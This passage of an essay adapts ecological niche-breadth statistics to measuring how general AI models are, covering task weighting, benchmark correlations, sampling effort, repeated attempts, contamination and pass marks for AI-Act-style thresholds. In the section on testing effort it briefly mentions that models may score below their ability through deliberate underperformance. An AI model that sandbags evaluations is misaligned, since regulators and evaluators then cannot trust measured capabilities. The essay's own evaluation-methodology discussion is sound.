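AI benchmarks also cluster in some areas, especially coding. In the earlier battery of five tasks (summarising, translation, algebra, programming and transcription), a system that can only write code passes one. If the examiner replaces the programming task with six coding benchmarks, the same system passes six tasks out of ten. Its coverage rises from 20 to 60 percent, enough to meet a 60 percent cut-off, although it has gained no new abilities. Splitting transcription into ten languages, which made the speech transcriber look general, can also make a general model look narrow. A model that passes every task except transcription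 has 80 percent coverage before the split and 29 percent (4 of 14 tasks) after it.

Nonlinearity arises when the plots are evenly spaced on the wrong scale. Ecologists measure soil moisture as a percentage of saturation, and equal steps may not matter equally to a mite. Colwell and Futuyma compare this to loudness, which people perceive on a different scale from the one physicists use to measure sound. If a small change in moisture matters a lot in the middle of the range and little at the ends, the species in the middle have broader niches than evenly spaced plots suggest. The site with most of its plots in the middle would then give the best estimates.

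The same difficulty arises in testing whether a model can answer questions about documents of different lengths. One list of ten tasks might run from 100 to 1,000 pages in steps of 100, and another might double from 2 pages to 1,024. A model that can handle up to 150 pages passes one task on the first list and seven on the second. Each list has even steps on its own scale, but neither scale measures how different the tasks are for a model. If reading 128 pages requires no abilities beyond those needed to read 2, the seven passes are closer to one pass.

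### Weighting tasks by how distinct they are

Colwell and Futuyma's remedy is to weight each category by how much it differs from the others, judged by which other species live there. Two plots with the same mix of plants and animals are probably much the same place for a mite, even if their moisture readings differ. The ecologist first calculates how much information an organism's species gives about which plot it came from, then divides this total among the plots to get the weights, so a plot with an unusual community gets a large share. Niche breadth is then calculated as if each plot were repeated in the table in proportion to its weight.

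In Colwell and Futuyma's worked example, the last eight of 12 categories contain much the same species. One species lives in equal numbers in eight categories, including the four distinctive ones, and another lives in equal numbers in the eight similar ones. Both have a breadth of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 without weights, but weighting changes the first to 0.93 and the second to 0.49. To avoid circularity, Colwell and Futuyma leave out the species they are measuring when they calculate the weights.

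Ecologists can also measure the similarity between foods directly. De Cáceres and Lapiedra, in *Usage of the niche metric functions (former 'resniche' package)*, compare pigeons in Barcelona, which eat wheat and sunflower seeds, with pigeons in Moià, which eat almost nothing but wheat. Allowing for similarity between seeds lowers the measured breadth of both diets, but it lowers Moià's more because the birds there eat more similar seeds.

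A more general formula comes from Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*. They complain that the usual indices rate a community of six species of barnacle as highly as one of six dramatically different species. Their alternative gives each pair of species a similarity Z between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). For each species i, they add up the abundance p of every species in the community, multiplied by its similarity to i:

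(Zp)ᵢ = Σ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

A parameter q sets how much more weight common species get than rare ones. With q at 0, the diversity of the community is

D = Σ pᵢ / (Zp)ᵢ

This is an effective number, so ten species with nothing in common have a diversity of 10. Each species contributes between 0 and 1, and less if the community contains many similar organisms.

Leinster and Cobbold wrote about living communities, so using their formula to weight AI tests is an adaptation. If tasks take the place of species and start with equal shares, the formula simplifies so that each task contributes 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every task in the battery, including itself. A task that resembles no other contributes 1. Six identical tasks contribute a sixth each, so together they count as one.

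Suppose that any two of the six coding benchmarks in the ten-task battery have a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs of tasks have a similarity of 0. Each coding benchmark contributes 1/(1 + 5 × 0.9), or 0.18, and all six contribute 1.09. The other four tasks contribute 1 each. The battery is therefore equivalent to 5.09 distinct tasks, of which the coding-only system passes 1.09, or 21 percent. The table shows the result for other similarities.

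| Similarity between coding benchmarks | Distinct tasks in the battery | Coverage of the coding-only system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 21% |
| 1 | 5 | 20% |

A rough estimate of similarity is enough to fix most of the problem. Even an estimate of 0.5, which is low for two coding tests, halves the system's coverage compared with the uncorrected figure.

With q set to 2, which corresponds to Levins' index, six identical coding benchmarks and four unrelated tasks would count as only 2.5 distinct tasks, because the formula treats coding as 60 percent of a population. That makes sense for a forest where 60 percent of the trees belong to one species. But the number of coding benchmarks in a test battery may only reflect how many of them researchers have published, so setting q to 0 is more suitable.

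The examiner should also calculate the weights once, from the whole battery, and use them for every model, so that another pass can only raise coverage. If the examiner applies the formula only to the tasks that a model passes, the result can fall when the model improves. Suppose a model passes translation and transcription, which have a similarity of 0, so they count as 2 distinct tasks. If it later passes speech translation as well, which has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the others, the three tasks contribute 0.67, 0.67 and 0.5, a total of only 1.83.

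All of this depends on estimates of how similar the tasks are. Experts could compare what the tasks require, but they will disagree. An examiner could instead follow Colwell and Futuyma more closely, using the results of other models in place of the census of other species, and treat two benchmarks as near-duplicates if models that do well on one also do well on the other. This involves less judgement, but Colwell and Futuyma specify that the other species must be sufficiently varied, and the models in current benchmark data may not be.

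### The dominant dimension in benchmark scores

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, examines how far benchmarks measure different things. Epoch AI tracks AI progress, and its Epoch Capabilities Index combined 39 benchmarks at the time. The study used principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. The benchmarks that dominate it range from science questions to programming and games, and all have positive weights of similar size, so Epoch AI interprets it as general capability.

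The second component was only borderline significant. It distinguished models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The remaining components were no larger than random data would produce.

If an examiner took similarities straight from such data, the correction for near-duplicates would almost stop working. When one component accounts for half the variation in ten equally related tests, the correlation between any two is about 0.45. Suppose unrelated tasks in the ten-task battery have this similarity, and coding benchmarks still have a similarity of 0.9 with one another. The whole battery then counts as 1.6 distinct tasks, and the coding-only system covers 51 percent of it instead of 21 percent.

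Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers improve each one. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

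Several features of the data support the view that the sample of models is narrow. The analysis covers only models with at least eight benchmark scores, which excludes speech transcribers and chess engines. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Adding many such systems would make scores on different benchmarks much less correlated. The data also mix older models with newer ones that are better at almost everything, so scores can rise together even on benchmarks that test different abilities, just as height and vocabulary rise together among children of different ages. Finally, Epoch AI filled in missing scores from each model's five nearest neighbours in the data, which probably strengthened the common pattern.

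Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, though Epoch AI does not consider it strong. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if every improvement carried over to other tasks. But it adds that training on this data might generalise very well.

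If a system can pass six coding benchmarks and fail everything else, then coding and translation are distinct tasks for measuring generality, however closely their scores correlate among general-purpose models. An examiner could include specialised systems in the reference group or remove the shared component before calculating similarities. In the example, removing the shared component brings the coding-only system back down to 23 percent.

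The dominant dimension is still useful for ranking general-purpose models by capability, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, but it can't show whether a model is general. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their domain, so a low score could come from a weak generalist or a strong specialist. Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, for example, does better in mathematics than its overall score would predict. These domain scores are closer to a capability profile, but three domains are too few to establish breadth.

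### Ten domains with equal weights

An examiner could borrow the categories of human ability that psychologists have developed over a century. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its categories from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities and each broad ability into narrower ones. Psychologists derived the theory from the correlations between many kinds of mental test, and it underlies most major intelligence tests.

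Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten domains and gave each a weight of 10 percent to "prioritize breadth". Each domain contains smaller tasks with fixed shares of the total. An AI that can do every task scores 100 percent. The table shows scores out of 10 in each domain for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
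| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Nearly two thirds of the improvement came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing. Neither model could store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers work around this gap by giving a model a very long text to consult, and reduce recall errors by letting it search. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. A regulator might disagree, because a model that looks up the right answer can still do the task.

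Newer scores on the same scale are scarce. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, tracks progress towards the definition on a dashboard announced in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. But in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, which newer models had long since overtaken. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists results for a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra, including 97.6 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6 percent on a test of computer use and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. These figures also suggest an uneven profile, but they do not give a score on the ten domains, and some dimensions that researchers have proposed remain untested.

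Equal weights are easy to explain, and they stop a provider from arguing for more weight on its model's strengths. Taking the domains from psychology adds some protection because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, the people proposing the definition cannot revise the theory behind it to suit themselves. But the paper also finds that important decisions remain open, including how to adapt human tests to machines, weight the domains and combine the scores.

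The choice of domains shows how much is open. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains to an older list of 16 broad human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six that are physical or sensory. They did so deliberately, because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory and does nearly the opposite. Its generality score averages four kinds of reasoning and then gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability:

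G = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

An AI with perfect reasoning and no physical ability would score 50 percent on this scale. Lacking a body would not lower its score on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues.

How finely a list divides abilities also affects the result. The older list treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, with nine equally weighted domains, GPT-5 would have scored 61 percent instead of 57. The older list also includes two kinds of mental speed, while theirs includes one. Splitting speed as well would bring the score back to 58 percent, if GPT-5 scored 3 out of 10 on each half. The changes are small because GPT-5's scores in these domains are not far enough from its average to shift the total more.

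Equal weights at one level can produce odd weights at the level below. Science is one of five equal parts of general knowledge, so it accounts for 2 percent of the total. Speed has ten parts, so moving a mouse pointer quickly accounts for 1 percent. Few people would consider pointer speed half as important to general intelligence as physics, chemistry and biology combined. That ratio results only from the number of parts in each domain.

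Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are one of many possible sets and that the total can mislead. An AI could score 90 percent without being able to store memories, so they recommend publishing all ten scores as well. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* includes stricter averages, such as the harmonic mean, which if applied literally would reduce GPT-5's total to 0 because one of its ten scores is 0. That seems too strict for a legal test, which has to recognise breadth in models that still lack an ability.

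Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage provide a simpler precedent for equal weighting, in a test the AGI Society also describes. They proposed ten substantially different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence. This amounts to measuring task coverage with equal weights and a cut-off of 80 percent.

### Equal, economic and hazard-based weights

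A regulator might instead give more weight to tasks that matter more. The table shows three sets of weights for five tasks, with invented figures. An office assistant passes the first two tasks, and a research tool for security and biology passes the last two.

| Task | Equal | Economic | Hazard-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write office documents | 20% | 45% | 5% |
| Write software | 20% | 35% | 15% |
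| Compose music | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Find security flaws | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Plan experiments on viruses | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| **Coverage of the office assistant** | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| **Coverage of the research tool** | 40% | 15% | 80% |

Both systems pass two of the five tasks. At a cut-off of 60 percent, a legal duty would apply to neither system under equal weights, only to the office assistant under economic weights, and only to the research tool under hazard-based weights.

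Economic weights are similar to the availability weights in Hurlbert's and Smith's indices, but they use the amount of work in the economy instead of the amount of food in the environment. A score that used them would measure how much of that work a model could affect. But they can make a system that does only a few common jobs, such as the office assistant, look general.

According to a leaked document, OpenAI and Microsoft privately used a cruder version of this idea, defining general AI by the money it would make. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that by this standard, BlackRock's investment software Aladdin and Google's advertising system are probably more general than language models. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same objection with the iPhone, which has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Economically weighted coverage is less vulnerable to this objection because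 Aladdin could score only the weight of the investment tasks it passes, however much money it managed. The objection still applies if a few tasks carry most of the weight.

The weights also depend on which data the regulator uses. Computing and mathematical work would count almost nine times as much if the regulator weighted each kind of work by its share of conversations in Anthropic's app instead of its share of US employment. Either share can change from year to year, so legal duties could start or stop applying to a model because the economy or the app's users had changed.

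Weighting tasks by hazard makes a generality score measure danger as well as breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues define several dangerous kinds of AI separately from general intelligence. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. They note that some of these could arrive before general intelligence does. A government may well want to regulate the research tool in the table because of what it can do with viruses and security flaws, but a direct test would show those abilities more clearly than a generality score.

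Equal weights, after a correction for near-duplicates, fit the AI Act best for deciding whether a model is general. The Act's definition refers to "a wide range of distinct tasks", so distinctness is relevant, but it doesn't mention economic value or danger. Other weights are also defensible, and a regulator could check whether using them would change a model's status. A model that passes nine of ten tasks stays at or above a cut-off of 60 percent unless the task it fails carries more than 40 percent of the weight. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, which is enough to put such a model below the cut-off if it fails the physical tasks. Whether to include physical tasks, and at what weight, could therefore matter more than all the other weights together.

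## How the amount of testing changes measured breadth

A model's measured breadth depends on testing effort, meaning how many tasks, items, attempts, prompts and tools an evaluation uses. Even a well-weighted battery gives a poor picture of a barely tested model. Ecologists have the same problem with rarely seen species, which tend to look specialised. An insect seen only three times can be recorded on at most three plants, even if it visits thirty. Sampling only a few tasks makes a coverage figure imprecise, while giving the model little chance to succeed at each task usually makes the figure too low.

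### Why rarely seen species look specialised

Imagine an insect that visits ten kinds of flower equally often. Three sightings will show it on an average of 2.7 kinds, five on 4.1 and twenty on 8.8. Levins' index has a similar bias. It depends on Σp², the chance that two visits are to the same kind of flower, and a sample of k visits overstates that chance. On average, the sample gives

Σp² + (1 − Σp²)/k

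For this insect, Σp² is 0.1 and B is 10. Three sightings give an average sum of 0.1 + 0.9/3, or 0.4, so B comes out at only 2.5. This bias is worst for generalists. For an insect that visits a single kind of flower, Σp² is 1, so the second term is zero and one sighting is enough to get B right.

Field data alone can't show how large the bias is, because nobody knows what else the insect would have visited. Fründ, McCann and Williams (2015), in *Sampling bias is a challenge for quantifying specialization and network structure*, therefore simulated 7,700 networks of animals and the resources they use. In the simulation, each animal prefers resources that match its own traits, and one parameter sets how picky it is. The researchers took two samples from each network. The small sample averaged 5 observations per animal species, as in many published studies, and the large one averaged 1,000, more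 than any real dataset they knew of.

In the small samples, measures of specialisation were typically too high by 10 to 30 percent of their range. The errors were largest in the most generalised networks. Among these, networks with 40 animal and 40 resource species had a niche overlap (how similar the animals' diets are) of 0.94 in the large samples but 0.24 in the small ones, so animals with nearly identical diets appeared to eat mostly different things. Highly specialised networks showed little or no bias. The small samples often still ranked networks correctly, with a correlation above 0.92 for the plain count of resources used, but every network had the same average number of observations per animal. Sampling varies far more between real studies. *Antagonistic interaction networks are structured independently of latitude and host guild* drew on 28 studies in which the number of recorded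 interactions varied by a factor of 1,000.

Research on lemur diets provides a recent example. In *Untangling Sampling Bias From Lemur Dietary Specialization*, Vasenina, DeSisto and Mucha (2026) tried to predict how many kinds of plant the literature lists for each lemur species. The amount of research on a species predicted this better than five of its traits combined, including body mass, group size and whether it eats fruit. Some of that link may be circular, since a lemur that eats more plants could also generate more records. Either way, the literature may be missing about half of the pairings of a lemur species with a plant genus. It contained 2,614, and the researchers extrapolated a total of between 5,177 and 5,800.

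Sampling bias may even have reversed a general finding. Ecologists expected species-rich tropical communities to be more specialised than temperate ones, and several studies agreed. According to *Specialization of Mutualistic Interaction Networks Decreases toward Tropical Latitudes* (2012), others found no trend once they accounted for sampling bias or plant diversity. Using more than 3,400 networks, *Climate-driven specialisation in plant–pollinator networks peaks outside the tropics* finds that pollinators are least specialised in the tropics. The simulations suggest that uneven sampling could have produced the earlier pattern. A network with more resource species needs more observations, so the same amount of fieldwork samples tropical species less completely.

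### How ecologists correct for unequal effort

Dividing the number of resources by the number of sightings doesn't correct for differences in sampling. The insect on ten flowers would score 0.9 flowers per sighting after three sightings and 0.44 after twenty, although the insect hasn't changed. Colwell (2012) warns that such ratios seriously distort comparisons of species richness and that ecologists should never rely on them.

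Rarefaction instead cuts the larger sample down to the size of the smaller one. Suppose one insect has 100 recorded visits, ten to each of ten flowers, and another has five visits to four flowers. The ecologist draws five of the first insect's visits at random, counts the different flowers visited, and repeats this many times. The average is 4.2 flowers, so at equal effort the two insects look about equally broad.

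Observing both insects the same number of times makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the bias, because both samples are small. In five visits, an insect that uses 40 kinds of flower equally would appear on an average of 4.8 of them, and one that uses ten equally would appear on 4.1, so the fourfold difference between them would almost disappear.

Ecologists can also compare samples that are equally complete. *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) combines this with the first approach. For an insect, completeness is the share of all its visits that go to flowers already on the ecologist's list. It can be roughly estimated from the flowers seen only once, because if they make up much of the record, the next visit will probably add another flower. The insect with five visits to four flowers has three flowers seen only once, so its record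 is about 1 − 3/5, or 40 percent, complete. An insect with five visits to one flower has none, so the ecologist can stop watching it much sooner.

Hill numbers are the family of effective numbers that includes the plain count of resources, Shannon's version and Levins' B. The general formula is

D = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q))

D is the count when q is 0 and Levins' B when q is 2. The formula is undefined when q is exactly 1, but D approaches Shannon's version as q approaches 1. A higher q gives rare resources less weight, which makes D less sensitive to sample size. In the lemur data, extrapolation about doubles the count of pairings but raises D at q = 2 only from 1,084 to between 1,265 and 1,471.

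Extrapolation uses the rarest observations to estimate what is still missing. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* recommends extending a plain count to at most two or three times the smallest sample, though Shannon's and Levins' measures can be extended further if the data aren't too sparse. When a sample is too small, extrapolation can also underestimate how much is missing. Fründ and colleagues tested a popular estimator, Chao1, on networks whose links they knew. Many of the small samples contained only 10 to 30 percent of the links found in the large ones, but Chao1's estimates were 30 to 80 percent.

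Another remedy is a null model, which *Research frontiers in null model analysis* (Gotelli, 2001) defines as a model that deliberately leaves out the mechanism of interest. To test whether an insect is selective, an ecologist simulates one that isn't, gives it the same number of visits and compares the results. If ten flower species are equally common, an unselective insect will choose the same species twice running 10 percent of the time, so two sightings on one species are weak evidence of selectivity. Five sightings on one species would happen by chance once in 10,000 cases. *Null Model Analyses of Specialization in Plant–Pollinator Interactions* (Vázquez and Aizen, 2003) found more extreme specialists and generalists in five real networks than its null model predicted, but most of the excess came from differences in how often species interacted. Null models can also overcorrect. Most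 assume that no species is selective, and Fründ and colleagues point out that this exaggerates the bias for selective species.

Confidence intervals show how far an estimate might be off by chance. *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences* gives a 95 percent interval of 0.77 to 0.79 for Smith's measure, based on 1,975 whiptail lizards. With 20 lizards and the same diet, the chapter's formula would give 0.63 to 0.90. *Reconstruction of plant–pollinator networks from observational data* (Young, Valdovinos and Newman, 2021) presents a method for estimating the error in a whole network, which is most useful for rarely seen species. The usual intervals don't correct for bias, though, so a narrow one can still miss the true value.

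The best protection is to collect enough data. Fründ and colleagues suggest making at least two to four times as many observations of each species as there are resources it might use. In *Dietary Response of Black‐Backed Jackals (Lupulella mesomelas) to Contrasted Land Use*, Roberts, Degrugillier and colleagues (2025) set a target in advance of at least 30 droppings per site in each of four seasons, because earlier studies had found that number adequate for carnivores. No single target suits every study, since *Revealing biases in the sampling of ecological interaction networks* found that the effort needed depends strongly on both the sampling design and the structure of the network.

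### How many tasks to sample

Applying these lessons from ecology to AI tests is an extrapolation, though the statistics of random sampling are the same for tasks as for flowers. Task coverage avoids the main ecological bias if an examiner draws the tasks at random from a longer list. A model that can do 60 percent of the list will pass an average of 12 tasks out of 20, or 240 out of 400, so both sample sizes give the right estimate on average.

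A plain count of passes tends to rise as a model is tested on more tasks. Under Moës's stopgap definition for the AI Act, for example, passing ten tasks from an official list could have been enough for a model to count as general. A narrow model that can do 5 percent of the tasks would pass about one in a sample of 20 and about 20 in a sample of 400, so it could qualify only because the examiner tested it more.

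Coverage from a small sample is still imprecise. If the true coverage is c and the examiner draws n tasks, about 95 percent of estimates will be within

1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n)

of the truth. At a true coverage of 60 percent, that is about 21 percentage points for 20 tasks, 10 for 100 tasks and 5 for 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

Suppose a duty applies to any model whose measured coverage is at least 60 percent. With 20 tasks, a model whose true coverage is 50 percent has a 25 percent chance of reaching the cut-off, and one whose true coverage is 70 percent has an 11 percent chance of missing it. With 400 tasks, both errors almost disappear. But a model whose true coverage is exactly 60 percent will score above or below the cut-off about equally often, however many tasks the examiner adds.

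If the law instead specified 100 tasks and the examiner tested all of them, there would be no error from sampling tasks. But the result would describe only those 100 tasks, and developers could train their models on them.

### Many items from few tasks

A large number of items in a battery can make an evaluation look more precise than it is. In the example of the two foxes from *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences*, one fox ate a hare and the other ate 99 mice. The chapter uses the term "sacrificial pseudoreplication" for treating the 100 prey as independent samples. Because one fox ate all 99 mice, they provide a lot of evidence about its diet but very little about foxes in general. Similarly, if a model answers 99 history questions correctly and fails the only algebra problem, it has passed 99 percent of the items but only half of the tasks. Another 99 history questions would give the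 examiner almost no new information about its breadth.

To see how much this matters, suppose a model's true success rate averages 60 percent over all tasks but varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The examiner tests n tasks with m items each. The variance of the estimated average is

V = B/n + W/(nm)

where B is the variance between tasks (0.09 here) and W is the average variance between items within a task (0.15). The table shows three ways to use 1,000 items.

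| Tasks | Items per task | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | ±19 points |
| 100 | 10 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | ±3 points |

An examiner who treated all the items as independent would report a margin of ±3 points in every case. With only ten tasks, even an unlimited number of items would leave the margin at about 19 points.

Dhar and colleagues argue mathematically for testing on varied tasks. They argue that averaging over n tasks reduces the estimation error by a factor of about √n compared with testing one, assuming that the examiner draws tasks independently from a single distribution and draws independent items from each task. An estimate from 100 tasks would then be about ten times as accurate as one from a single task with the same number of items.

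The factor of √n is right, since both terms in V shrink in proportion to n. But the paper then gives the error as proportional to 1/√(nm), which would make it depend only on the total number of items. That doesn't follow from an earlier step in the same proof, where the error has two parts. One part shrinks as the examiner adds items to each task. The other is proportional to 1/√n, so it shrinks only as the examiner adds tasks, and it can't be left out. Correcting the mistake strengthens the paper's case for diversity, because extra items can't replace extra tasks.

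The assumption of independent draws is harder to satisfy, because researchers tend to build benchmarks for tasks that interest them or are easy to mark, and some benchmarks nearly duplicate others. The theorem also concerns average performance, so it applies to task coverage only if each task is scored pass or fail.

### Repeated attempts

Language models can give different answers to the same task, so an examiner also has to decide how many attempts to allow. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and the examiner counts a task as passed if any attempt succeeds. With k independent attempts, the chance of passing a task is 1 − 0.95^k. The table compares this model with one that always solves the same 40 tasks and never solves the others.

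| Attempts per task | Tasks passed, 5% chance on each | Tasks passed, same 40 every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 92 | 40 |

Suppose one model has a 5 percent chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and a second model reliably passes five of them and fails the rest. One attempt per task can't distinguish the two, since both pass five tasks on average. Repeating the test can, because the second model will keep passing the same five. If attempts are independent, the first model looks like a specialist after one attempt per task and like a generalist after fifty, when it will have passed about 92 tasks at least once. In practice, attempts are seldom fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a task may misunderstand it every time.

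Allowing a system fifty attempts at a task makes sense only if someone can recognise the successful one. A programmer can run fifty versions of a program and keep one that works, but a patient given fifty different pieces of medical advice has no comparable way to check which is right.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count an insect's single visit to a plant as a full link between the two. In simulations by Fründ and colleagues, most measures that used only the presence or absence of links needed 23 to 37 observations per animal to become accurate, while most that used their frequency needed 15 to 24. In AI tests, the counterpart of frequency is the share of attempts that succeed, which averages 5 percent for the first model in the table whether the examiner allows one attempt or fifty.

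Estimating success rates accurately also takes enough attempts at each task. If passing a task requires succeeding in at least 60 percent of attempts, a model with a 50 percent chance of success on every task should have a coverage of zero, and one with a 70 percent chance should have a coverage of 100 percent.

| Attempts per task | Measured coverage, 50% chance on each | Measured coverage, 70% chance on each |
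|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 10 | 38% | 85% |
| 50 | 10% | 95% |

With few attempts at each task, a weaker model will pass some tasks by luck, and a stronger model will fail some it would usually pass. Adding tasks makes the estimate of breadth more precise but doesn't correct this error.

### Prompts, tools and time

A better method of observation can reveal links that watching alone misses. *Plant pollinator networks adding the pollinators perspective* added pollen data to a field survey with 4,265 recorded contacts. The average number of plants per pollinator rose from 2.9 to 4.1, and fewer species looked like extreme specialists. The new links went mainly to species that already had many, although the researchers had expected rare species to gain the most. A crude method may therefore understate the breadth of generalists in particular.

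In AI testing, a better method can mean better prompts, more tools or more time. Players got more out of GPT-3 than *AI Dungeon* used just by writing better prompts. The humanoid robot scores came after five practice attempts at each task. A time limit can also make a system fail many tasks at once. If an examiner stops every run after an hour, a model that needs two hours for each long task fails all of them, even if its work would have been good.

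The effort put into testing also affects what a result means. A genuine pass shows that the model can do the task with the prompts and tools it had, but a failure shows only that this set-up wasn't enough. Models may also score below their ability for other reasons, including deliberate underperformance.

Giving a model tools can make it seem more general than it is on its own. If the examiner connects it to a translation service, a pass in translation may depend entirely on the service. A calculator or search engine is less of a problem, because success still depends on when the model uses it and what it does with the result. The examiner should give every model the same general tools, exclude any that do the whole task, and publish the list of tools with the score.

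### Leaked test items

A model may have seen the test questions and their answers during training. Suppose it has memorised a share s of a task's items and can solve a share a of the rest. Its score will be

s + (1 − s)a

If a model answers 50 percent of unleaked items correctly, and 30 percent of the items have leaked and it gets all of those right, it scores 65 percent. It would then pass a task with a 60 percent pass mark that it should fail. Adding more items from the same pool doesn't help, because the same share of them will have leaked. Blüthgen and colleagues had a more encouraging result with small samples. Their measure of specialisation for a whole network varied by less than 5 percent when they kept only half of the British flower visits or a tenth of the Argentinian ones, but they too expect a small sample to be enough only if it has no systematic bias.

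Leaked test questions can distort measured breadth more than they distort an average score. Old public benchmarks have had more time to spread across the internet than new private ones, so a model may pass in subjects with old tests and fail in equally easy subjects with new ones.

To check whether a model has memorised answers, examiners can write new questions, keep some of them secret or change the details of familiar ones. If the model scores much higher on the old versions than on equally hard new ones, that suggests memorisation. For example, models have solved famous logic puzzles but failed trivial variants of them. Examiners could also remove a fact that a question depends on. A model that still gives the exact answer more often than guessing would explain has probably seen the question before. This is similar to a laboratory control used by Roberts and colleagues, who processed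 blank samples alongside the jackal droppings so that any prey DNA in a blank had to be contamination.

### Which effort to fix

A regulator could require the same testing effort for every model, or enough effort to show what each model can do. Equal effort is easier to check, but a standard prompt may suit one model better than another. Ecologists face a similar problem, because the same number of sightings gives a more complete record of a specialist species than of a generalist. Letting each developer choose the best prompts for its model avoids this, but developers with more money can search for longer. A reasonable compromise is to fix the tools, the time per task and the number of attempts, and to give every developer the same limited budget for preparing prompts on practice tasks that aren't in the test.

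The right number of attempts per task depends on the purpose of the test. For deciding whether a model can do many tasks "competently", as the AI Act requires, the success rate per attempt is more relevant than whether the model succeeds once in fifty attempts. For judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, one success in fifty may be enough, because the attacker can keep trying. A regulator could publish both figures, but only the success rate per attempt is a sensible measure of generality.

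With a fixed number of runs, giving each task more attempts means testing fewer tasks. With 4,000 runs, an examiner could give 400 tasks ten attempts each or 80 tasks fifty attempts each. At 60 percent coverage, the sampling margin would be about 5 percentage points with 400 tasks and about 11 with 80. Fifty attempts give a more reliable result for each task, but 80 tasks are too few to measure breadth precisely. An examiner could start with ten attempts per task and repeat only the tasks whose success rate is close to the pass mark.

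Not every model needs the full set of tasks. If a model passes 90 of the first 100 randomly chosen tasks, it is almost certainly above a cut-off of 60 percent, and 300 more tasks are unlikely to change that. A model that passes 63 is close enough to the cut-off to need the larger test. The regulator should set the stopping rule in advance, because an examiner who could stop at any time might do so when the result was the one they preferred.

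## Deciding what counts as competent performance

A model's success rate on a task, however precisely estimated, shows competence only once someone has set a pass mark. The mark can be a fixed score, a level of human performance or a share of the model's own best result. Suppose a model translates 70 percent of a set of letters correctly, and its best result on any task is 95 percent, in algebra. It passes translation if the mark is fixed at 60 percent. It fails if the mark is the 90 percent that professional translators achieve, or 76 percent (80 percent of the model's own best result).

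### Comparing a system with its own best

Ecologists use an own-best mark to measure the range of temperatures that suits a cold-blooded animal, an approach Raymond Huey and R. D. Stevenson set out in 1979. Ecologists plot the animal's performance at something, such as sprinting, against its body temperature. Thermal performance breadth is the range of temperatures over which the animal reaches a chosen share of its maximum, often 80 percent. The table gives sprint speeds for two invented lizards, in metres per second.

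| Body temperature | Fast lizard | Slow lizard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| 25 °C | 2.0 | 0.46 |
| 30 °C | 2.7 | 0.50 |
| 35 °C | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| 40 °C | 1.5 | 0.41 |

The fast lizard has to reach 80 percent of 3.0 metres per second, or 2.4, and does so at two of the five temperatures. The slow lizard has to reach only 0.40, so it passes at all five and has the broader range. Yet the fast lizard is more than twice as fast at every temperature. If a lizard needs to run at 1.5 metres per second to escape a predator, the fast one can escape at four temperatures and the slow one at none.

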